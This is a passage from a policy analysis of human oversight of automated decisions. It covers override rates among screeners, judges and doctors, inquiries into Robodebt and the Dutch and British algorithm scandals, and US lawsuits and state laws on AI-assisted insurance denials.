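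Valdivia and colleagues also calculate that the scale classed 140 of 269 severe cases as non-severe at its recommended threshold. A reply, *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), objects that this figure comes from a pilot version, not the version published in 2010 or the system in use since May 2013. It adds that the criticism of how courts use the scale relies on a single professional. Both objections are sound. One judge's experience shows that overriding a score can be justified, but it does not show how often Basque judges follow scores or how often they are right to reject them.

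The reply also argues that risk scales generally predict better than personal opinion. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) agree, citing a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared the two directly, and conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. A judge who rejects scores by instinct would therefore probably do harm over many cases, even if a few rejections were as well founded as García's.

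### Overrides by call screeners and judges

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. One of the best counterexamples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, a screening tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records.

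Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The screeners used a tool that scored the risk to children, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

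The likely reason is that they had heard the call. A screener who has just listened to a teacher describe a child's bruises has information that the county's records lack, and can notice when a low score makes no sense. The screeners had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while a Polish adviser who rushed through a list of set answers had little information beyond what the program had. But the fault made the tool show the wrong scores. A correctly calculated score that is misleading is harder to notice, and the study provides less evidence that screeners can do this.

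In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that group did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

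The better judges seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. A judge might, for example, put too much weight on a violent detail in a police report. A ban on overrides would improve the decisions of most of these judges but worsen those of the best. An average for the whole court would hide this difference because the many poor judges would outweigh the few good ones.

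Judges may also use a score differently for different defendants. Valdivia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail in Kentucky, where judges' decisions varied with the defendant's race even when the score was the same. They also cite research from Virginia, where sentences for rape fell after courts introduced a risk assessment, apparently because a low score made leniency easier to justify. A count of overrides would not show whether judges in either state had improved on the score.

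### Doctors whose unaided detection fell

The screeners and the better judges relied on their own knowledge and skill. A study of colonoscopy suggests that working with AI may weaken such skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen, and many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas when they use it.

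*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105.

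Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when clinics introduced the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The researchers' statistical analysis included patients' age and sex, but other factors, such as busier clinics, could also lower detection.

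It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. The study covered colonoscopies only up to March 2022, a few months after the centres introduced AI, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be easier to reverse, for example by reminding them that they were working without the software, but until then the effect on patients would be the same.

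A doctor using AI may still find more adenomas than the same doctor did before using it. The danger is greatest when the software is unavailable or misses something, because detection then depends on the doctor alone. The study measured detection without the software, so it does not show whether doctors using it also overlook more of what it misses. If they do, they are less able to catch the errors that human review is meant to catch.

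The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but someone who is competent when appointed may not remain so after two years of approving recommendations. A hospital could check this by having doctors perform some examinations without AI and tracking their detection rates. A benefits office could have its referees decide a few appeals each month without an AI draft. A decline is harder to detect in new staff who have always worked with the software, because they have no earlier performance to compare against.

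### What an override rate can and cannot show

Poland's rate of 0.58 per cent looks like proof of rubber-stamping, but careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also override few results. With *p* again as the share of results that are wrong, *c* as the share of those that reviewers correct and *r* as the share of correct results that they reverse,

override rate = *c* × *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*).

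An office that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table gives four hypothetical ways staff could change 58 of 10,000 results, assuming that every change to a wrong result corrects it.

| Situation | Wrong before review | Wrong ones corrected | Correct ones reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive staff | 100 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Inaccurate system, inattentive staff | 2,000 | 58 | 0 | 1,942 |
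| Inaccurate system, changes at random | 2,000 | 12 | 46 | 2,034 |
| Very accurate system, staff who distrust it | 10 | 0 | 58 | 68 |

An independent estimate of *p*, the share of results that are wrong, would help to show how large *c*, the share of errors that reviewers correct, could be. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of results they change, so *c* cannot exceed the override rate divided by *p*. If an independent check had found that 10 per cent of the Polish results were wrong, advisers could have corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the errors. If only 0.5 per cent had been wrong, advisers could have corrected all of them at the same override rate.

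An office could estimate *p* by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases from the full file, without seeing the software's result. The sample has to include cases where reviewers accepted the software's result, since missed errors are found only there. Complaints cannot replace this sample, because people may not know how they were classified. One Polish job seeker told researchers that he did not know which category he was in, or even that there were categories.

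The sample does not need to be huge. If staff recheck 300 randomly chosen accepted results and find no errors, the true error rate among accepted results is probably below 1 per cent. Where rare errors could be disastrous, the office would need a larger sample or a separate check of the most serious cases.

An office could measure reviewers' attention more directly by mixing test files with known mistakes into their normal work and stopping those files before they affected anyone. Allegheny's technical fault created a similar test by accident. The share of mistakes that reviewers catch gives an estimate of *c*, and test files with correct results can be used to estimate *r*. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's result, as Durham did in at least one exercise, shows how often they change their minds after seeing it.

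Records of working time can expose the worst cases, such as a 40-page file approved in 15 seconds, though a long review is not necessarily careful. Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases also helps, since the American study could separate good judges from poor ones only by looking at them individually.

These methods work best when someone can eventually establish the right answer, which courts cannot do for defendants they jail. In Poland, it is unclear what the correct category would have been, because the help people received could change their chances of finding work. An office should therefore measure how often its experts agree before treating their decisions as correct.

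Language models make overrides harder to count. The Polish program produced one of three categories, so any change was easy to see. If a model drafts a benefits ruling and the referee corrects a legal citation, rewrites two paragraphs and still refuses the claim, one office might count this as overriding the draft and another as approving it. To produce comparable figures, offices would have to record separately whether the referee changed the outcome, the reasons or only the wording.

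## What inquiries and courts found after automated public decisions failed

An override rate is meaningless if no official reviews a case before the decision takes effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared benefit records with tax records and, in most cases, billed people for supposed overpayments without an official examining the file. A royal commission, which can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, later investigated the scheme. Inquiries and lawsuits have also exposed failures in the Netherlands and Britain. The evidence they uncovered shows who knew about each problem, who could have acted and how long people had to wait.

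### How Robodebt turned a correct income into a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their fortnightly pay to the Department of Human Services, but the tax office often had only an employer's total for the year. When the two did not match and the person could not explain why, Robodebt averaged the employer's figure over the period and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

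Suppose a student earns A$1,820 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then studies without pay for 16 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$18,200, which averages A$700 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 10 fortnights of work | 16 fortnights of study |
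|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$1,820 | A$0 |
| Pay after averaging | A$700 | A$700 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$300 |
| False overpayment | None | A$200 |

The student owes nothing, but the system bills her for 16 × A$200, or A$3,200. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring hers to A$3,520.

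An honest answer to the department's letter could produce this result. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's figure, which for the student would be the correct total for her year. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), people who confirmed the figure got no warning that the system would then average it.

Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who analysed the method for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

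Before Robodebt, the department had matched tax and benefit records for years, but staff reviewed only the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online.

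In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department, so it could expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the way of calculating payments would not change. Cabinet approved it as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

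The online system began full operation in September 2016 and sent out 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press had reported many false debts, and the national council of welfare organisations had explained to the minister why averaging was flawed. The government defended the scheme and kept it running. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that 81 per cent of the scheme's roughly 1.15 million reviews came after early 2017, when the problem was already public.

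Several institutions could have acted sooner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into Robodebt in 2017 and asked whether it was legal. Officials gave him a new opinion supporting averaging and an untrue explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. His report did not address whether the scheme was legal, and it concluded that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

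Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, did recognise the problem. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that about 210 of their decisions went against the scheme. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed, because an appeal would have led to a public ruling that could have ended the scheme. The tribunal members understood the error but could correct it only in the cases brought to them, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms they had epistemic access but too little causal power.

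An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. Two recipients then sued, and the department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on it that November and settled the second case, with a court declaration against the method.

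Carney puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion, and later compensation raised the cost to about A$2.4 billion.

The commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But in 2015 the department had run a manual version of the scheme in which staff also relied on employers' figures when people didn't respond. Bringing staff back would have helped only if they had time to ask employers for actual pay records and permission to drop debts they could not prove.

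### What has become law in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal specifically with automated decisions. The government accepted both, but a year later the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed them as "ongoing". Little of what the two recommendations call for had become law by early December 2026.

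| Recommendation on automated decisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consistent legal framework for automation in government | Not law |
| A clear way for people to seek review | A reformed tribunal since 2024, but no general right specific to automated decisions |
| Plain-language notice that an agency automates decisions, and how | Partly law: a narrower duty of disclosure starts on 10 December |
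| Publication of rules and algorithms for experts to examine | Not law |
| A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Not law |

The new disclosure duty applies to companies as well as agencies. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially inform, and the kinds of personal information the programs use. A policy could meet this requirement without mentioning that the program averages annual income, so someone with a Robodebt letter would learn that software was involved but not why its result was wrong.

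In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop the missing framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported that by November the department had not said when it would publish a draft. An independent MP's bill for a mandatory framework was still before the House of Representatives.

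Parliament has done more about the institutions that failed. The new tribunal can publish important benefit decisions, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* reports that officials must now by law assist the Ombudsman, who has also gained new powers to obtain information. These changes address real weaknesses, because officials had misled the Ombudsman and ignored the tribunal. Carney is less confident about the Ombudsman's new powers, because the office already had strong powers and did not use them.

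Similar problems have appeared since. Carney cites a 2025 finding by the Ombudsman that the employment department had failed to update its automated suspension and cancellation of unemployment payments to reflect a change in the law. In November 2025 the government made it mandatory to use a tool to decide how much home care older people receive. Human assessors collect the information but cannot override the result. By July 2026 people had asked for 834 internal reviews. The Senate had by then passed a bill to let assessors use their judgment again, but the lower house had not.

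In 2026, the government also proposed a bill to let computers make some decisions about disability support that involve judgment. Santow and Sacher (2026) called it "baffling" to allow this with so few safeguards after Robodebt.

### Two Dutch systems

Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance and pay the rest of the cost themselves. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid their whole share, the tax administration could demand the entire year's benefit back. A parent who was €100 short on a €2,000 contribution might have to repay a €10,000 benefit. Officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and the demands drove families into serious debt.

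From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk to help choose whom to investigate. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score.

The all-or-nothing repayment rule, however, came from officials' strict reading of the law, not from the software. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned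 the next month.

These parents could appeal to human judges, but many lost because the judges applied the same harsh rule. A right to human review would have helped them only if the reviewer could also reduce a disproportionate demand. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester that attributes such failures partly to complicated appeals, a lack of legal aid and political pressure for strict benefit conditions.

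SyRI was a separate Dutch system that combined government records on subjects such as work, taxes, benefits and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents that it had assessed them. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found too few safeguards.

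The government told the court that SyRI was a fairly simple system that did not learn by itself. The judges could not check this because the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) uses SyRI to show what happens when the law relies on individuals to challenge a system they do not know has assessed them. In this case, organisations could sue without first finding someone SyRI had wrongly accused.

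### Exam grades and visas in Britain

In 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and told England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, an algorithm set the number of each grade mainly from the school's past results, then assigned them in rank order. If nobody at a school had earned an A in chemistry in the previous three years, even an excellent pupil ranked first in 2020 was unlikely to get one.

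The algorithm set about 40 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places, below teachers' predictions. Those predictions were generous, so a lower grade was not necessarily wrong. When the government used the predictions instead, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. The stronger objection is that a pupil's grade depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

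Outsiders had little influence on the algorithm. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual wanted non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

From 2015, the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, used another simple tool to sort visa applications into red, amber and green. An official still decided each application, but red ones received more scrutiny. Nationality was one of the factors, and the ministry kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky. Campaigners argued that this created a loop, because officials refused more applicants from a listed country and the refusals then became evidence that the country belonged on the list.

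The loop can occur even when there is no difference between applicants. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants from each of two countries, one rated red and the other green, have a weakness in their application. If officials find eight of the ten from the red country and four of the ten from the green country, the red country's refusal rate is twice as high. Someone who sees only the refusals will conclude that its applicants are riskier.

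Two campaign groups challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory. In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using it and to redesign the process, without accepting their allegations, so no judge decided whether it was unlawful. Popescu Ljungholm attributes the failure to the lack of any check before the tool was used. Equality law was in force, but nobody had to check that the tool complied with it.

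### Who could have stopped each system, and who did

| Case | Who could have stopped it | Who did | How long it took | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials; the Ombudsman could have exposed it | The government, after two recipients sued | Three years and two months from full operation | Ignored law, then missing enforcement |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament, the tax administration and the courts | The highest administrative court ended the all-or-nothing rule | Two years and two months from the ombudsman's report | A harsh law strictly enforced, and ignored law on discrimination |
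| SyRI | Parliament and ministers | A court, after campaign groups sued | About six years from when the law took effect | Missing safeguards in the law |
| Exam grading | Ofqual and the education secretary | The government and Ofqual, after protests | Four days from the A-level results | Missing law: no outsider could block the method |
| Visa streaming | The Home Office | The Home Office, after campaign groups sued | About five years | Missing enforcement, if the tool was unlawful |

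Trufanova's complaint that existing mechanisms are vague and insufficient fits only some of these cases. Robodebt broke a clear rule that benefits depended on actual fortnightly income. A more precise statute would have made little difference to officials who already had legal advice against the scheme and withheld it from Cabinet. In the Dutch benefits case, stricter enforcement of the repayment rule would have done more harm.

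Use of the exam algorithm ended quickly because its effects were so visible. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. University places depended on the results, and parents and schools could complain on the pupils' behalf. People received Robodebt letters at different times, with no explanation of the calculation. Residents whom SyRI assessed usually received no notice. How fast a government corrects an error therefore seems to depend partly on whether the people affected can see it and make themselves heard.

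### What simple rules can show about AI

Most of these systems were not AI in the usual sense. Robodebt relied on division, and the exam algorithm was a statistical formula that Ofqual published. The Dutch benefits model, which learned from data, is the clearest exception. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that Robodebt's harms were entirely predictable because its algorithm was comparatively simple. A system that simple might fall outside the EU's AI Act.

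The failures in how the calculation was used could happen with any software. A department that wants savings can ignore legal advice about a language model, just as it can ignore advice about averaging. It can also require people to disprove the software's result, leave the telephone number off the letter and settle the lawsuits it expects to lose.

AI could also make such a failure harder to prove. Anyone with payslips could show with simple arithmetic that an averaged debt was false, and one legal argument applied to every such debt. But if a model gives too much weight to a change of address in one case and misreads a doctor's letter in another, correcting the first error may not help the second person. A court might need evidence from thousands of cases to find a pattern.

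Carney tests Australia's protections with two hypothetical schemes. One is identical to Robodebt except that it is legal, and the other uses a sophisticated machine-learning or language model, with equally attractive projected savings. He doubts that either would have ended under the old system without a change of government. Robodebt fell because a court could find it unlawful, and judges have fewer grounds to stop a scheme that is inaccurate but lawful. He thinks the reforms since then give individuals adequate ways to correct errors, but do too little to prevent harm across a whole scheme.

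### What inquiries cannot show

These findings don't show how often automated public decisions fail, because inquiries study systems that have already caused a scandal. If these five came from a group of 50, the failure rate would be at least 10 per cent, but it could be as low as 0.1 per cent if they came from 5,000.

Even counting the systems in use is hard. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a study of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, iTnews reported. Popescu Ljungholm acknowledges that SyRI and the visa tool are unusual because litigation and investigations produced enough documents to reconstruct how they worked. Other systems may work well and attract no attention, or fail without anyone finding out.

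Hindsight is another problem, because a warning looks decisive after a disaster. Officials receive many legal warnings, and some turn out to be mistaken. This argument is a weak defence of Robodebt, because its officials repeatedly received the same specific warning from different lawyers and tribunal members. It is more relevant to the exam algorithm, which Ofqual had to design within months and with no perfect alternative.

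Inquiries can also disagree about who was to blame. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined the six people the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 and the other by misleading colleagues while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal's development as minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the investigators reached "very different conclusions" from the royal commission about his conduct. He has an obvious interest in this reading. The dispute concerns his responsibility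 and does not affect the finding that averaging was unlawful.

Officials have also caused scandals without algorithms. In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office wrongly treated long-settled residents, many from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants, and detained or deported some of them. In the 1970s, the Australian government had a blanket policy of refusing unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer holidays. So Robodebt does not prove that people would have treated benefit claimants better.

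A common argument against automation is that it spreads one error across many people before anyone notices. The process before Robodebt covered about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. At those rates, an error that took three months to discover would reach about 5,000 people under the old process and 260,000 under Robodebt. The Australian Academy of the Humanities accepts that staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations, but points out that they would have worked more slowly and perhaps been easier to challenge.

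This reply is right about scale but less convincing about detection. The summer benefits policy also spread one error across many people, because staff everywhere followed the same instruction. Carney reports that a High Court ruling corrected it within months. The press and welfare organisations identified Robodebt's error about four months after the system went into full operation, but the government continued for almost three more years. Automation made the delay far more harmful, because the system could send thousands more notices each week with little staff time.

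When the same error runs through many cases, it is at least easier to correct once a government admits it. In 2020 Australia could identify the debts it had calculated by averaging people's income and announce refunds for about 381,000 people together. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to reopen the files one by one.

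## Health coverage decisions in the United States

Private insurers in the United States often decide, in effect, whether a patient gets a treatment, because few people can pay for surgery or weeks of nursing care themselves. They now use software at almost every step of that decision. Several states have responded with laws requiring a person to take part before an insurer refuses coverage, but the laws differ in how much that person has to do.

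### How an insurer reviews a request

Prior authorisation is an insurer's check, before treatment, that a health plan covers it. Suppose a hospital wants to send an 80-year-old with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. The review typically has five steps:

1. The hospital sends the insurer a request with medical records and codes for the diagnosis and the care. The hospital's own AI may have written some of the notes.
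2. The insurer's software checks whether this care needs authorisation, extracts information from scanned records and looks for missing documents.
3. The software or an employee compares the request with the insurer's coverage policy. If the request fits, the software may approve it immediately.
4. Otherwise a reviewer, often a doctor with the title of medical director, decides whether the care is medically necessary, meaning appropriate for this patient's condition.
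5. If the insurer refuses, the patient or hospital can appeal to the insurer and usually, after that, to an independent reviewer. AI can draft the appeal too.

The insurer may review the case again during the stay to decide how many more days to cover. In claims review, which usually follows treatment, it decides whether to pay the bill and how much to pay. It may also "downcode" the bill, paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

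State insurance commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84 per cent used AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). That figure covers many tasks, including disease management. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) shows that, for prior authorisation in individual plans, 52 insurers reported using, planning to use or exploring AI to approve requests, while only 9 reported this for denials.

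It makes sense to automate approvals first, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can deprive a patient of necessary care. But if software approves the easy requests, the reviewer knows that every remaining one has failed an automated check. The reviewer can take that failure as a recommendation to refuse, even if the software never refuses anything, and doctors in the trials described earlier often followed wrong advice.

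### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Cigna sells health insurance and administers plans for employers. Members sued it in 2023 over PxDx, a "procedure-to-diagnosis" process that checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna's policy accepts for that test or treatment. They allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The allegation appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). If both figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these requests in total.

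Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. The company describes PxDx as a way to speed up approvals and send mismatched claims to a medical director. It says the director can approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. This list does not mention the patient's medical records, so even on Cigna's account, a doctor could correctly confirm that two codes did not match without discovering that a clerk had mistyped one.

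In March 2025 the court dismissed the members' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money, but it let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and California's unfair competition law. Cigna's plan promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity, and Courthouse News reports that the judge thought a director who merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan. He was deciding only whether the complaint could go ahead and did not rule on whether its allegations were true. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million members. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides will argue over that request until March 2027.

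The case against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the industry, recounts how the main plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, so his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

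The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care, knowing that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. An employee who let one patient stay longer might then have had to shorten another's stay.

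UnitedHealth replies that medical directors make its coverage decisions and that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025 a judge held that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had written in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

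The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings it expected. UnitedHealth must also hand over evaluations of the staff who recommend care and records of its internal AI Review Board. But it can keep the source code, data and rules secret, so the plaintiffs may learn how staff used a prediction without learning why the tool made it. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a larger group of patients and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

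Both cases rely heavily on what the insurers promised in plan documents. An insurer could weaken similar future lawsuits by promising less, unless a statute requires a doctor's judgment anyway.

### What successful appeals can show

The alleged 90 per cent reversal rate counts only denials that people appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the hospital has since sent a missing document. The rate is therefore not an error rate for nH Predict, although social media posts have presented it as one.

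*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations decided in June 2024. They denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials appealed.

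Insurers denied 120 of every 1,000 requests. About 22 of those denials were appealed, and about 21 were reversed. The other 98 were not appealed, so their error rate is unknown. If they were all correct, about 21 of the 120 denials were wrong, but if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 114 were. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care.

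The reversal rate was lower for two other kinds of care after a hospital stay. Insurers reversed 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to a companion report cited by the American Hospital Association. People also choose which of these denials to appeal, so that choice alone probably does not explain a reversal rate of 95 per cent.

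naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent where insurers processed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. But the study concerns admission to a facility, while Lokken's case is about when to end a stay, so it cannot show what nH Predict did. If people appealed at similar rates everywhere, insurers must also have reversed about 92 per cent of appealed denials that did not come from naviHealth. Poor first reviews are evidently not confined to one company.

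The Minnesota court also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing makes the tool a plausible cause, though the company may have changed other things.

Carroll (2025) cites a KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage in which people appealed only 11.7 per cent of prior authorisation denials and won 81.7 per cent of those appeals. In a separate KFF survey of patients whose insurers had denied claims, 24 per cent could not get the recommended care and 24 per cent reported a decline in their health.

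### How much judgment the state laws require

By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. A hypothetical case shows how their wording differs. An insurer's doctor with the right qualifications signs 300 denials in an hour, all of which software recommended. That is an average of 12 seconds per denial, ten times the average time alleged against Cigna. The doctor sees the request and the software's reason on the screen, and could open the medical records but does not.

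The descriptions below follow National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for Iowa, Georgia, Utah and Washington, Mondaq for Indiana and Oklahoma, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) for Arizona. The last column is an interpretation that a court might disagree with.

| State | What the wording requires | Do the 300 signatures comply? |
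|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (bill) | A "qualified human professional" reviews the decision first | Probably |
| Iowa, since July 2026 | AI is not the "sole basis", and a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial | Arguably, if signing counts as making the decision |
| Indiana, for downcoding | No automated tool is the "sole basis" unless a person has first reviewed the medical record | Arguably, if a colleague has read the records |
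| Georgia, from January 2027 | A clinical peer participates in the review, and AI does not supersede that peer's judgment | Arguably, if signing counts as participating |
| Arizona | A health care provider reviews the case independently | Probably not |
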